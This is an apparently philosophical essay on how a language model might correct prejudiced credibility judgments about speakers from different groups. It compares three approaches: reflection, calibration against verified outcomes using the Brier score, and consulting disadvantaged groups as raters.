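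Which should the model give up? Suppose it starts out 90% confident that the groups are equally reliable, which is odds of 9, and treats its own verdicts as evidence. If it trusts those verdicts, it will think such a gap unlikely between equally reliable groups, say 5%, and likely if B speakers really are less reliable, say 80%. Bayes' rule then gives odds of

9 × 0.05/0.80 ≈ 0.56,

or a confidence of 36%. The model has reflected carefully and dropped the fair principle.

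Suppose the model also believes that it learned its impressions from writers who discounted group B. It would then expect to find the gap whether or not B speakers were less reliable, so both figures are 80%. The odds stay at 9 and its confidence in the principle stays at 90%, so it has to change its verdicts. A weaker suspicion also helps. If the model puts the chance of such a gap between equally reliable groups at 40%, it remains 82% confident in the principle.

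The result depends on what the model believes about where its verdicts come from. Those beliefs are a background theory of the kind Daniels had in mind. A language model could well have such a theory, because its training text is likely to include histories of prejudice and research on stereotypes as well as prejudiced writing. But the principle supports only equal treatment of the two groups and does not determine which figure they should share.

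### Sherman's objection

The philosopher Benjamin Sherman thinks that reflection of Fricker's kind will usually fail. In *There's No Justice* (2016), he doubts that anyone could have the stable disposition she describes, and argues that even if someone could, her theory would not give good guidance on avoiding injustice.

Sherman's main argument is that a hearer never has a reason to make the correction. If she thought she was giving a speaker too little credence, she would already have given more, and if she thinks the amount is right, any increase will look like a mistake. *The Inevitability of Aiming for Virtue* (Madva, 2019) quotes him as writing that "your own present judgments will always seem correct to you". He cites Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." It would be similarly odd to say, "Her word deserves 80%, but I give it 60%." Sherman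 also cites research on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think their judgments more objective than they are. He expects that a hearer who reviews a prejudiced verdict will probably approve it and then hold it more firmly.

A hearer who accepts that he is probably biased could adopt a policy of giving more credit to members of stigmatised groups. Alfano (2015), in *Becoming Less Unreasonable*, restates the objection that he wouldn't know when to apply the policy or how much credit to add. Suppose the model credits B speakers at 60% on subjects where it underrates them and at 80% on subjects where it doesn't. Adding 20 points everywhere would correct the first figure but make the model treat B speakers as infallible on the other subjects. Alfano adds that people who adjust a figure from a starting point tend to stop too soon, so he expects most corrections to be too small.

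Copying someone better is the traditional way to acquire a virtue, but Sherman argues that people will choose role models who share their faults, because a hearer who considers himself reasonable is unlikely to admire somebody who judges very differently. Sullivan and Alfano argue in *Negative Epistemic Exemplars* that a hearer who corrects her prejudice well will also be hard to spot, because visibly trying to believe someone is itself disrespectful. They add that people often resent those who are conspicuously better than the norm, and may copy the flaws of those they do admire. Good examples are also scarcest in the communities that most need them. Developers face a version of Sherman's problem when they choose raters whose judgments look sensible to them.

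Like Sherman, Auerback (2021) doubts the remedy. In *Just How Testimonial, Epistemic, Or Correctable Is Testimonial Injustice?*, Auerback accepts Fricker's description of the credibility deficit but concludes that Fricker has not shown how a virtue could correct it.

People and models can have several conflicting estimates of a speaker's credibility. This weakens the argument that a hearer would already have changed her mind, which assumes that she has only one. She can sensibly say, "Her word deserves 80% confidence, but I have been giving it 60%." Schuster and colleagues, for instance, sometimes found that a model called one source more credible but believed the other.

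The argument fits language models badly for another reason. In ordinary use, a conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, the numbers set by training. A model can therefore recognise in one conversation that it underrates B speakers and underrate them again in the next. According to Sherman, that belief would already have led to a revision, but no lasting revision has followed. Developers would have to make the repair, for instance by training the model on its corrected answers. Experiments are needed to show how often models notice such errors.

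### The replies to Sherman

Alfano accepts much of Sherman's argument. He distinguishes explicit biases, which a person can notice by introspection, from implicit ones, which she cannot. She may sincerely reject the claim that women are less competent and still associate competence more closely with men. Reviewing her opinions won't reveal that association, so Alfano looks for other ways to improve.

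The first is to learn from negative role models, people one admires and resembles but who have faults one is prone to. Asking "What mistake would my dad make?" may be more useful than asking what a saint would do, and most people know more flawed people than saints. Sullivan and Alfano explain how this could help someone who believes she already judges fairly. She sees a colleague she respects ignore a friend's idea, much as she might have done, and feels uneasy about him. Her confidence in her own verdicts doesn't prevent this, because she is judging his conduct. She asks only afterwards whether she does the same.

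That works if she recognises the conduct as wrong. Sullivan and Alfano admit that thoroughly unjust people may not notice the example, and that emotions such as her unease aren't always reliable. A juror at Tom Robinson's trial saw eleven other men make the same mistake and had no reason to feel uneasy about any of them.

Alfano also recommends asking friends to challenge one's biased behaviour and challenging theirs in return. He cites experiments in which confrontation seemed to help both the person confronted and the person confronting them. But a friend has to notice the bias to challenge it, and people choose friends much as they choose role models. Confrontation therefore works best when the friend has different prejudices.

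His remaining suggestion is to choose or redesign one's surroundings. Watching for every biased thought is exhausting, but a person can arrange once to spend more time with members of the group she may be misjudging. A model's developers control its surroundings and could, for example, have it assess a statement before it learns who made it. This would prevent some prejudice but also withhold legitimate information, such as whether the speaker was present at the events she describes.

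Madva defends Fricker more directly. He denies Sherman's claim that people's present judgments always seem correct to them. Many people who are committed to fairness notice that their immediate reactions conflict with that commitment, and they feel guilty about it. These people are counterexamples to Sherman's claim. According to research that Madva cites, pointing out the conflict makes them less likely to draw stereotyped conclusions. This helps less with people who feel no conflict, because it depends on a commitment to fairness that they may not have.

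Madva also points out that people get a lot of feedback. If two people disagree about when a shop opens, a listener might believe the more confident man and later find out that the other person was right. She can learn from the mistake and improve without becoming perfect, just as a basketball player can practise free throws without expecting to make every one. But she learns of her mistake from the shop's opening hours, not from reflection. Such feedback is common for trivial matters but much rarer in the disputes where prejudice does most harm.

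Some of Madva's evidence comes from training that changes people's automatic reactions. In one exercise, participants saw a photograph of a black man with the description "Arrived at work an hour late" and had to choose between two explanations, that a power cut had reset his alarm or that he was irresponsible. After many such examples, explanations based on circumstances came to mind more easily and racial stereotypes less easily. Madva would like to see larger replications. In another study, Hungarians in their mid-twenties played a 20-minute online game from the point of view of a member of the Roma minority. At least a month later, they still reported much less prejudice against Roma people, and also against refugees, whom the game never mentioned.

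These studies show that attitudes can change, but not that anyone's credibility judgments became more accurate. Madva himself says that the Hungarian study did not directly test whether players believed Roma testimony. A person could come to like a group more and still trust its members' word too little, or start trusting it too much.

Madva partly agrees with Sherman's side. He thinks Fricker is mistaken when she sometimes writes as if self-criticism comes first, because another person or an event usually has to supply some counter-evidence before anyone starts to reflect. But he also thinks that institutions won't change unless many people reconsider whom they believe, so no reform can do without reflection. That is a good argument that reflection is necessary, but it leaves open whether reflection will succeed.

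Sherman replied to Alfano in 2015 and to two other critics, Lacey Davidson and Daniel Kelly, in 2016, both times in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. He later co-edited the book in which Madva's chapter appeared. Sherman disagrees with his critics less than his title suggests. According to Alfano, Sherman is open to the idea that people should cultivate humility and thinks avoiding particular vices may work better than pursuing a virtue. Alfano agrees about avoiding vices but doubts the advice on humility, because monitoring your own humility is a poor way to become humble.

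### What reflection has to start from

Reflection can correct a prejudice only if the person has at least one relevant belief that the prejudice hasn't shaped. Solomon, in his village, has no such belief, because his general belief about women fits his verdicts on the women he knows. If he searched for conflicts, he would find none. The jurors in *To Kill a Mockingbird* are in a similar position, though with less excuse. Their general beliefs about black men agree with their verdict on Tom Robinson, so they wouldn't find a contradiction by reflecting either.

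Even a judge that holds a fair principle can restore coherence by giving it up, as the model did when its confidence fell to 36%. The method allows this, and the judge may have thousands of confident verdicts conflicting with one abstract principle. Rawls treated some convictions, such as the injustice of racial discrimination, as fixed points that any acceptable principle has to fit. But he considered them only provisionally fixed, and they help only a judge who already holds them.

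The judge can also keep the principle and explain the conflict away. The model in the example, which believes that A and B speakers are equally *honest*, could decide that B speakers are easily confused and go on crediting them at 60%. Its beliefs would then be consistent, and it could sincerely deny that it thinks B speakers are liars. Herbert Greenleaf does something like this when he attributes Marge's suspicions to female intuition. To rule this out, the fair principle would have to cover competence as well as honesty. But groups sometimes differ in what they have had the chance to learn, so a principle that broad would be false on some subjects.

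A prejudice can also survive in beliefs that aren't about speakers. Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, distinguishes prejudice against a speaker from prejudice against the content of what she says. Tom Robinson testifies that he did chores for Mayella Ewell, his white accuser, without pay because he felt sorry for her. The jurors find it absurd that a black man would pity a white woman. Lowe imagines a juror who has completely overcome his prejudice against black speakers but still has these ideas about how black men and white women behave. He would find Tom more credible than before but might well convict him anyway.

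The same thing can happen to the model after it has corrected its estimate of group B. Suppose it now correctly treats B speakers as 80% reliable, so that each report multiplies the odds by 4, but its training has led it to assign a certain kind of claim, such as a complaint about a respected employer, only a 5% chance of being true. A B speaker's report then raises the odds from 1/19 to 4/19, a probability of about 17%, and the model still rejects the claim.

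The model may then drift back towards its old estimate. Lowe observes that people who keep saying implausible things come to seem less reliable. Suppose a quarter of what B speakers report seems implausible to the model, and it gives those reports a 0.17 chance of being true and the rest a 0.80 chance. The average is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.17 ≈ 0.64. If the model used these verdicts to update its estimate of the group's reliability, the estimate would fall from 0.80 to 0.64, most of the way back to where it started. Lowe concludes that people need to criticise the wider ideology that produces both kinds of prejudice. For a model, that would mean examining a large share of what it believes about society, not just its reliability estimate for each group.

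Some faults also prevent their own discovery. In LSE's *Intellectual Vice and Self-awareness*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam argues that a careless thinker can still collect evidence of her carelessness, whereas a closed-minded one is badly placed to see that he is closed-minded. Cassam calls faults like closed-mindedness stealthy vices. A person might still learn about such a vice from others, but Cassam notes that prejudice can prevent this too. In the example, the model keeps its fair principle only if it believes that it learned its impressions from writers who discounted group B. B speakers are often the people best placed to report this, but the model discounts their reports.

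## The view that verified outcomes should correct it

Reflection may never lead the model to believe B speakers, but somebody could check whether they were right. Suppose a tenant says that her heating was off for nine days in January, and the boiler's log shows that it burned no gas on those days. She was right, and someone who thinks tenants exaggerate would see the same record. On the outcome view, speakers should gain or lose credibility according to how often such checks confirm what they say, so nobody has to find an unprejudiced judge first.

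### Antony's answer to the bias paradox

The philosophical argument for this view comes from Louise Antony's answer to her own bias paradox. Her answer is naturalist, meaning that it studies how people acquire knowledge empirically, as W. V. O. Quine had recommended. Jones (2005), in *Feminist Epistemology*, explains that for naturalists, good biases help people track the truth and bad ones prevent them from doing so. Whether a bias is good or bad is then a factual question, which a person can investigate without being free of bias, much as someone with poor eyesight can discover that she misreads road signs.

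Everyone expects the future to resemble the past, for example. David Hume pointed out that nobody could learn this from experience, because past experience is evidence about the future only for someone who already expects the resemblance. People can't give up the expectation, and it generally serves them well. Antony says that biases of this kind "pay their way" by leading to empirical success.

Other habits of mind are less reliably useful. Antony describes the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie's work on why adults accept the sentence "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. The trait is striking and dangerous, so people attribute it to the whole kind. They do the same with groups of people they regard as alien, but not with their own. A few notorious false claims by B speakers could therefore lower the reputation of all B speakers among A writers, and a model could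 learn that distrust from what A writers write. Counting the false claims in a fair sample would expose the mistake, because the notorious cases would be a small part of the sample.

Antony also thinks it matters who does the counting, because an inquiry is objective to the extent that the inquirers don't care how it comes out. That is why she thinks tobacco companies shouldn't pay for research on smoking. By the same reasoning, a housing office shouldn't check its own tenants' complaints. Since few people are indifferent to everything, she wants inquirers whose interests differ, so that no single group's interest controls the result.

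### Who decides what is true

One objection is that checking requires agreed ways of finding the truth, and prejudice may have shaped those too. According to Jones, the philosopher of science Helen Longino complains that naturalists take some knowledge claims for granted. Scheman (2013) reads Antony as exempting much of scientific method from political criticism. If a method favours one group, people who use it to look for bias will get biased answers and think they have checked for bias.

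Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, illustrates the difficulty with a dispute about early humans. Anthropologists used to think that men developed tools to hunt big game. From the 1970s, others argued that women developed them to gather and prepare food, and drew attention to different artefacts. Each side used its own assumptions to decide which objects mattered. Archaeologists have since found women buried with hunting tools, but that didn't settle the question. The women may have hunted, or they may have been the wives of important hunters. A defender of the old theory can also call them rare exceptions.

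Naturalists reply that methods are open to correction as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* explains that feminist empiricists are willing to revise the norms of inquiry based on how good the resulting theories are. Clough's *Having It All* (2004) distinguishes ordinary doubts about a result from a general doubt about whether evidence can justify anything. Clough discusses a book in which the biologist Ruth Bleier used evidence to criticise sexist claims in sociobiology for more than eight chapters. But in the introduction, Bleier said her own facts were no freer of values than her opponents' and defended her arguments only as better at disrupting the status quo. Clough thinks Bleier could simply have appealed to the evidence, which supported her.

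Kristina Rolin offers a different reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* summarises. She argues that in any given context, people are entitled to rely on some beliefs by default until someone challenges them. Those beliefs can serve as the standard for judging other beliefs, even though they also come from a particular social position. In a 2020 paper also called *The bias paradox*, Tobias Engqvist worries that this makes justification depend on which challenges people happen to raise and leaves a gap between justification and the world.

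Engqvist closes the gap by requiring that a person's grounds actually make her belief likely to be true. He imagines two employees of the same company. Henry, a cleaner of colour who went to a poor school, thinks skin colour affects a person's chance of becoming chief executive. Magnus, a white manager, thinks it doesn't, because he knows his colleagues and trusts them to be fair. Each man's belief fits everything else he believes, but only Henry's grounds lead to the truth, because many people of colour never get the education the job requires. Engqvist's requirement explains how one position can be better than another when neither is neutral, but Henry and Magnus would still have to look at who gets educated and who gets promoted to find out which of them is in the better position.

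Longino's own solution relies on the scientific community, which she thinks is objective to the degree that it has public venues for criticism, responds to that criticism, shares standards and gives its members equal intellectual authority, allowing for differences in expertise. Jones doubts that this avoids the problem. Longino wants to exclude creationists while including people who were denied expertise for political reasons, and it is hard to see how a community could do both without assuming that some disputed claims are true.

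So a check always rests on something that nobody has checked. This matters more when the check needs more interpretation. The burials need a lot of interpretation, while the boiler's log needs very little, and the tenant and the landlord would probably both accept the log even if they agreed about nothing else.

### Checking statements and adjusting the model

To correct a model this way, a developer first draws a random sample of statements on one subject by members of each group. The sample must include statements the model disbelieved, because a sample of only the statements it believed would be skewed.

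Next, checkers establish whether each statement was true, without relying on the speaker's word or on anybody's opinion of her. They do this best if they don't know which group she belongs to and have agreed beforehand what will count as evidence. If they can't tell whether a statement was true, they should record it as unknown instead of false.

The developer then compares how reliable the model thinks each group is with the share of that group's statements that proved true. Suppose the model rates A speakers as 80% reliable and B speakers as 60% reliable, and checkers find that 197 of 246 statements from each group, or 80%, were true. The model is right about A and underrates B by 20 percentage points, which a swap test alone could not have shown.

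The two samples need to contain similar statements. If A speakers mostly report what is on their payslips and B speakers estimate unpaid hours from memory, A speakers will be right more often because their task is easier.

This comparison can also catch prejudice about what people say. In the earlier example, the model rated B speakers correctly but gave their complaints about a respected employer only a 17% chance of being true. If most of those complaints turn out to be true, the developer can see that 17% was too low.

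The last step is to adjust the model. The developer could replace 60% with 80%, but blending the two figures is safer when she has few checks. Suppose she treats the model's 60% as if it came from 20 earlier statements, 12 of them true. If she then checks 20 more and finds 16 true, the new estimate is 28/40 = 70%, and half of the prejudice remains. After 246 checks, the estimate is 209/266, or about 79%. A cautious developer would therefore leave more of the prejudice in place for groups with few checked statements.

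Rolin, in *Philosophy of Science*, reports the philosopher Audrey Yap's concern that people's stereotypes sometimes persist despite contrary evidence. Models have an advantage here because a developer can train a model on the checked statements until its estimates change, although experiments have to show how well that works.

### A score that rewards honest estimates

Training requires a numerical score, and some natural choices would teach the model to exaggerate. The quadratic or Brier score avoids this. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If a model gives a statement a probability f of being true, the penalty is

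(f − o)²,

where o is 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it proves false. A lower score is better.

For a speaker who is right with probability p, the average penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term on the right depends only on the speaker, so the model can't change it. The second is the square of the model's error about her, which is zero only when f equals p. The model therefore gets its best average score by stating the speaker's true reliability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

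For a B speaker who is right 80% of the time, an estimate of 0.6 gets an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20, and an estimate of 0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The table compares this squared penalty with a simpler one, the distance between the estimate and the outcome.

| Stated reliability (true value 0.8) | Average Brier penalty | Average plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
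| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under the plain distance, the model does best by treating the speaker as infallible. With a speaker who was right 40% of the time, it would do best by never believing her. The Brier score penalises giving a speaker too much credit and too little equally.

It also rewards different answers than human ratings do. If most raters think B speakers are right 60% of the time, a model trained on their ratings gains by agreeing with them. Under the Brier score, the same estimate would lose the model 0.04 per statement on average, however many raters agreed.

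The score also encourages the model to look for better evidence about a speaker than her group membership, because a correct group average can hide large differences between individuals. Suppose half of the B speakers are right 95% of the time and the other half 65%. A model that gives all of them 80% is calibrated for the group and has an average penalty of 0.16. If it can tell the two kinds of speaker apart, perhaps by whether they were present at the events they describe, its penalty falls to about 0.14.

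### How many statements someone has to check

The number of checks depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a reliability p and a margin of error m, the usual formula at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

With p = 0.8 and m = 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 statements. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many, nearly 1,000. Showing that an estimate is wrong takes far fewer. If B speakers are right 80% of the time, checking about 42 statements gives a four-in-five chance of showing that an estimate of 60% is too low.

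The 246 statements cover only one group on one subject. A group may know a lot about housing and little about tax, so a developer who wants figures for five groups on twelve subjects needs 60 samples, or 14,760 checked statements. She needs more samples to study a subgroup, such as older women within one of those groups. The formula also assumes that the statements are independent. Twenty-five statements from each of ten people provide much more information about those ten than about their group.

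Collecting 246 settled cases is feasible for statements about deliveries, opening hours or the weather. It is much harder when each check takes an investigator a week, and for some kinds of testimony nobody could collect that many.

### Where nobody establishes the truth

Asylum claims are a clear example. An applicant says that soldiers detained and beat her because of her brother's politics. The government she fled probably holds any records, and an official who refuses her claim seldom learns what really happened. The decision often depends on whether the official believes her, so the file records another credibility judgment with no independent check on it.

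Officials can't rely on recognising a lie when they hear one, because people are poor at this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), combined studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies.

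Suppose a developer used judgments of this quality as her record of the truth. For a group whose members tell the truth 80% of the time, the record would show

0.80 × 0.61 + 0.20 × 0.53 ≈ 0.59.

For a group whose members tell the truth 60% of the time, it would show about 0.58. A difference of 20 points in honesty would shrink to less than 2 points, and a slight prejudice among the officials would easily outweigh it. Adding more officials wouldn't help if they all shared the prejudice. Even a perfect lie detector would show only that the applicant was sincere, and sincere people can be wrong about dates, places and who attacked them.

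Allegations of assault in private raise a similar problem. Often only two people were there, and they disagree. A court may acquit the accused, but that means only that the prosecution didn't prove its case, not that the accuser lied. Convictions can also be wrong. A developer who treated the verdict in *To Kill a Mockingbird* as correct would record Tom Robinson's denial as false and train the model to believe men like him less.

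Only the person in pain can observe it directly. Doctors can look for a cause, but failing to find one doesn't show that the patient feels no pain. Bueter describes how doctors long attributed women's seizures, pelvic pain and other symptoms to hysteria, a diagnosis that the main psychiatric manual dropped only in 1980. Some researchers now argue that many of these women had endometriosis, a painful disease that doctors still underdiagnose. An outcome record kept at the time would have counted many true reports as false. Doctors have also called women's heart attack symptoms "atypical" because they differ from men's, so even where a physical cause exists, the usual check may work better for one group than another.

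A developer could use a group's accuracy on subjects that can be checked to estimate its accuracy on subjects that can't. If B speakers are right about their heating 80% of the time, perhaps the model should give their reports of assault an 80% chance of being true. This is better than giving them 60% because of a stereotype, but it is still a guess, because people have different reasons to lie about the two subjects and different chances of being mistaken. The developer can't test the guess without verified outcomes for assault reports, which she doesn't have.

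### Testimony about values and experience

Some testimony has no outcome that could verify it. When a woman says that a colleague's remark humiliated her, a recording can show what he said but not how she felt. Her later statements may fit her first one, but they come from the person whose word is in question.

When she says that the remark was degrading, she is also making a value judgment. Some feminist empiricists think evidence bears on value judgments too. Rolin describes Elizabeth Anderson's argument that emotional experiences can count as evidence for or against a value judgment, so people can revise their values in response to them. If everyone who receives remarks of a certain kind feels diminished by them, that is some reason to call the remarks degrading. But this evidence consists largely of reports by the people whose credibility is in dispute, so a model that underrates their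 credibility will also underrate the evidence.

Miriam Solomon, whom Rolin calls a constructive critic of this approach, also points out that empirical tests can show whether a value helps researchers discover things, but not whether it is morally right. Bad values sometimes produce good science. A developer could find that treating such remarks as degrading helps a model predict who will resign, but that would not show that the woman was right to call the remark degrading. A Brier score could not be calculated for her judgment without first deciding whether to record the outcome as 1 or 0.

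## The view that the people disbelieved should correct it

On this view, the people a model disbelieves should correct it because they know things it doesn't. For example, a developer who has to record whether a remark was degrading could ask people who receive remarks like it. A prejudiced judge has trouble finding its own mistake, because the statements that would reveal it come from speakers it discounts. The view also includes a role for institutions, since disbelieved people can't correct anybody unless somebody has to listen to them.

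In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the history of American slavery to argue that moral argument can achieve little on its own. She argues that methods such as reflective equilibrium leave people exposed to biases that come from social power. In her history of the abolitionist movement, traditional arguments were largely ineffective, including the Golden Rule, which many slaveholders already professed.

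### Deficits without a prejudiced hearer

Anderson had earlier argued for institutional remedies in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012). She argues that even virtuous people may struggle to correct some biases alone, and that better principles for gathering and assessing testimony could help. *Resisting Epistemic Injustices* (Schlüter, 2021) explains how Anderson thinks the injustice arises. Hearers rely on markers of credibility, such as academic degrees and "correct" pronunciation, which some groups have less chance to acquire. Hearers also tend to favour their own group, and people who spend time together come to interpret events in similar ways, so an outsider's account may make little sense to them. These habits can be innocent, but they do harm when segregation keeps disadvantaged groups out of good schools and away from the people who run courts and universities.

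Relying on a marker such as a certificate can lead a model to trust one group less than its accuracy warrants. Suppose groups A and B are the same size. In each, half the speakers know a subject well and are right 95% of the time, while the rest are right 65% of the time, so both groups average 80%. Only people who know the subject can earn a certificate in it, and 80% of the knowledgeable A speakers have one, compared with 20% of the knowledgeable B speakers. A model that ignores group membership would be calibrated if it trusted certificate holders at 95% and everybody else at 75%. But its trust would then average 83% for A speakers and 77% for B speakers. It would underestimate knowledgeable B speakers most, because four in five of them have no certificate and would be trusted at 75% instead of 95%.

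A swap test would find nothing wrong, since changing the group label makes no difference. The example isn't testimonial injustice in Fricker's original sense either, because nobody in it is prejudiced. In her keynote abstract for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker later credited Anderson with a shift towards a wider concept that includes structural cases.

Raising the credibility of every B speaker would be a poor fix, because it would include those who know little. It would be better to give B speakers equal access to certificates, or to find a marker that both groups can acquire. Anderson proposes the much broader remedy of integration, in which groups mix as equals in every area of social life. Schlüter notes that this fits a large body of research in which contact between groups of equal status reduces prejudice.

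Institutional rules still need support from the people who apply them. Christman, in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, gives the example of affirmative action in the United States, which has worked less well because many white people don't share the reasons for it. Similarly, a developer who thinks a panel of B speakers is mistaken could accept its ratings and then give them little weight in training.

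Filtering the training text may be the closest equivalent to segregation for a language model. If a quality filter removes most of what a group writes, the model learns about that group mainly from outsiders. A developer can change the filter without deciding whether any particular speaker is right.

### Asking before discounting

Carmona proposes that, in individual conversations, a hearer who doubts a speaker should engage with her further. The physics teacher Magan did this when he asked Neetu a question of his choosing, and her answer showed him that she understood the project after all. Carmona criticises Fricker for leaving the hearer to correct himself without the speaker's help.

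Further conversation gives the hearer evidence about that particular speaker, and Carmona thinks it also builds trust. The speaker may then say things she would otherwise have kept to herself. The philosopher Kristie Dotson uses the term *testimonial smothering* for cases in which people hold back testimony because they expect their audience to misunderstand it. Estimating B speakers' reliability more accurately does not recover the testimony they withhold.

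An AI model that collects people's views could likewise ask follow-up questions before it discounts what they say. Suppose half of B speakers know the subject well, as before, but a prejudiced model thinks only one in ten does. It then expects a B speaker to be right 68% of the time instead of 80%. It asks her independent questions that knowledgeable people answer well 90% of the time and others 30% of the time. Each good answer triples the odds that she is knowledgeable.

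| Good answers so far | Credit from a fair model | Credit from the prejudiced model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 68% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 92% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |

The questions help, but the speaker has to give two good answers to reach the credibility that a fair model would have given her at the start. The table also depends on the model marking her answers fairly.

Carmona discusses a similar burden in the film *In the Heat of the Night*. Virgil Tibbs, a Black homicide detective, has to gather unquestionable evidence to convince a white police chief in Mississippi that a man the chief has arrested is innocent. She doesn't think disadvantaged speakers owe anyone this work, and she thinks people with more power should do more of it themselves, for instance by reading what members of the other group have written. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't trust somebody less for declining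 to answer its questions.

### The standpoint of the disadvantaged

Standpoint theory makes a stronger claim than Carmona does, that people in disadvantaged positions can come to see some things more accurately than people in privileged ones. The idea goes back to Hegel and Marx, and feminist scholars developed it from the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a building that one person simply walks into, while a person in a wheelchair sees stairs with no ramp. Disadvantaged people also often have to understand the people with power over them, who can get by without understanding them in return. For example, Māori people in New Zealand had to learn English to survive colonisation, but the colonists didn't need to learn Māori.

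A group has to achieve this advantage by working out together, through political struggle, how its disadvantage comes about. This achievement is a *standpoint*, as distinct from the perspective that everyone has because of their social position.

In *The bias paradox*, Tobias Engqvist illustrates the advantage with two scientists who want to know why rhesus monkeys mate more often when the females are ovulating. Karl assumes that the males take the initiative and spends months trying to find out how they recognise the right time. Josephine has for years watched scientists overlook women and female animals, and this experience leads her to consider whether the females initiate mating. She still has to test the hypothesis, and she soon finds that they do.

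The bias paradox arises because standpoint theorists claim this advantage while saying that all knowledge depends on social position, which seems to leave no neutral way to compare positions. In *The Bias Paradox in Feminist Standpoint Epistemology* (2006), Kristina Rolin proposes using default beliefs as the standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks the paradox arises from foundationalism, which requires any standard to rest on basic beliefs that owe nothing to social position. In her account, people must defend or change their beliefs when challenged, so not every belief is acceptable. She also treats the claimed advantage as a testable hypothesis. A developer could check, for example, whether wheelchair users are better than other raters at predicting which entrances will cause problems.

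Engqvist removes the contradiction by distinguishing subjective from objective justification, using the example of Henry the cleaner and Magnus the manager. Both men's beliefs about promotion are subjectively justified, he says, but only Henry's are objectively justified. Social position shapes everyone's subjective justification, and some positions provide objective justification more often than others. Engqvist also assumes that social position affects what people are likely to learn, not what they are able to understand, so Magnus could learn from Henry, and presumably a model could too.

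Both replies make the theory consistent, but they don't identify who has the advantage on a given subject. Engqvist explicitly leaves that question open.

### What happens when the raters change

Developers could apply the view by recruiting raters from groups the model underrates, paying auditors from those groups to look for errors, and letting people appeal when a model misjudges what they said. Two recent studies measured the effect of changing the raters, but they dealt with offensive or insensitive language, not with whether models believe testimony.

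In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked 828 people in the United States whether posts would be toxic to the group mentioned, such as Muslims or women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, particularly in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

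Some of the 27.5% disagreement is probably due to chance. If 70% of members and 70% of outsiders thought a post harmless, a panel of three members and a panel of three outsiders, each deciding by majority, would still disagree about it 34% of the time. The ratings are better evidence of a real difference, because for most groups, members' and outsiders' ratings differed by more than chance would explain.

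Suvarna and colleagues then trained two models on the members' ratings. One of them beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5% on posts held back for testing. The members' ratings also supplied the right answers for this test, so the result shows that a model can learn to agree with the members but not that the members are right. Still, their opinions are much of what anyone would want to know about what hurts their group.

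*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the raters' identity changes a model. The researchers collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The researchers then trained seven small models separately on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings.

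Changing the raters changed the models, but ratings from the disadvantaged group didn't always produce the higher score. Black participants already had a higher opinion of the original answers, so their ratings may have changed the models less. Whether the lower score is a failure depends on whose idea of emotional awareness the scoring uses.

How the researchers combined the ratings mattered even more. Training on every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes a related problem in hate speech detection, where majority labels misclassify communities' own language, including reclaimed slurs. Three later fixes did not restore accuracy on disputed posts, and the paper concludes that the people who label the data need to include members of those communities.

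*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) finds that telling a model to rate posts as a member of the group would is unreliable, though cheaper than asking the group itself. The instruction shifts all the model's ratings up or down, and the direction isn't reliably related to the group. The models rated politeness lower than people did on average (0.38 against 0.58), so an upward shift usually helped. On offensiveness, an upward shift moved ratings further from the group's own (r = −0.93). Elle also found that prompting reward models to favour a group's opinions wasn't enough to overcome their biases.

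Further training may not help either. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), fine-tuning models towards German culture made them more representative in only 18 of 48 comparisons within Germany, and the count for Mexico was the same.

These results don't cover auditors or appeals. An appeal has one advantage over a rating, which is that the person can point to the statement the model got wrong instead of judging an example somebody else chose. But a resident may never find out that a summary left out her account, and then she won't appeal.

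### Choosing whom to consult

A prejudiced developer may choose the wrong people to consult. Christman points out that before a society understands a complaint, it is hard to tell whether the people making it have gone unheard or are only pleading for special treatment. His example is people who want surgeons to amputate a healthy limb because it feels alien to them, and who say doctors haven't listened properly. He doesn't know whether they are right.

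A developer can consult people without first judging whether they are honest. To find out which groups to consult, she can run a swap test, which changes the description of a speaker but keeps the claim the same. The test can show which descriptions lower the model's estimate that the claim is true, whether or not the lower estimate is fair. The resulting list might include convicted fraudsters, so being on it should entitle a group only to be heard.

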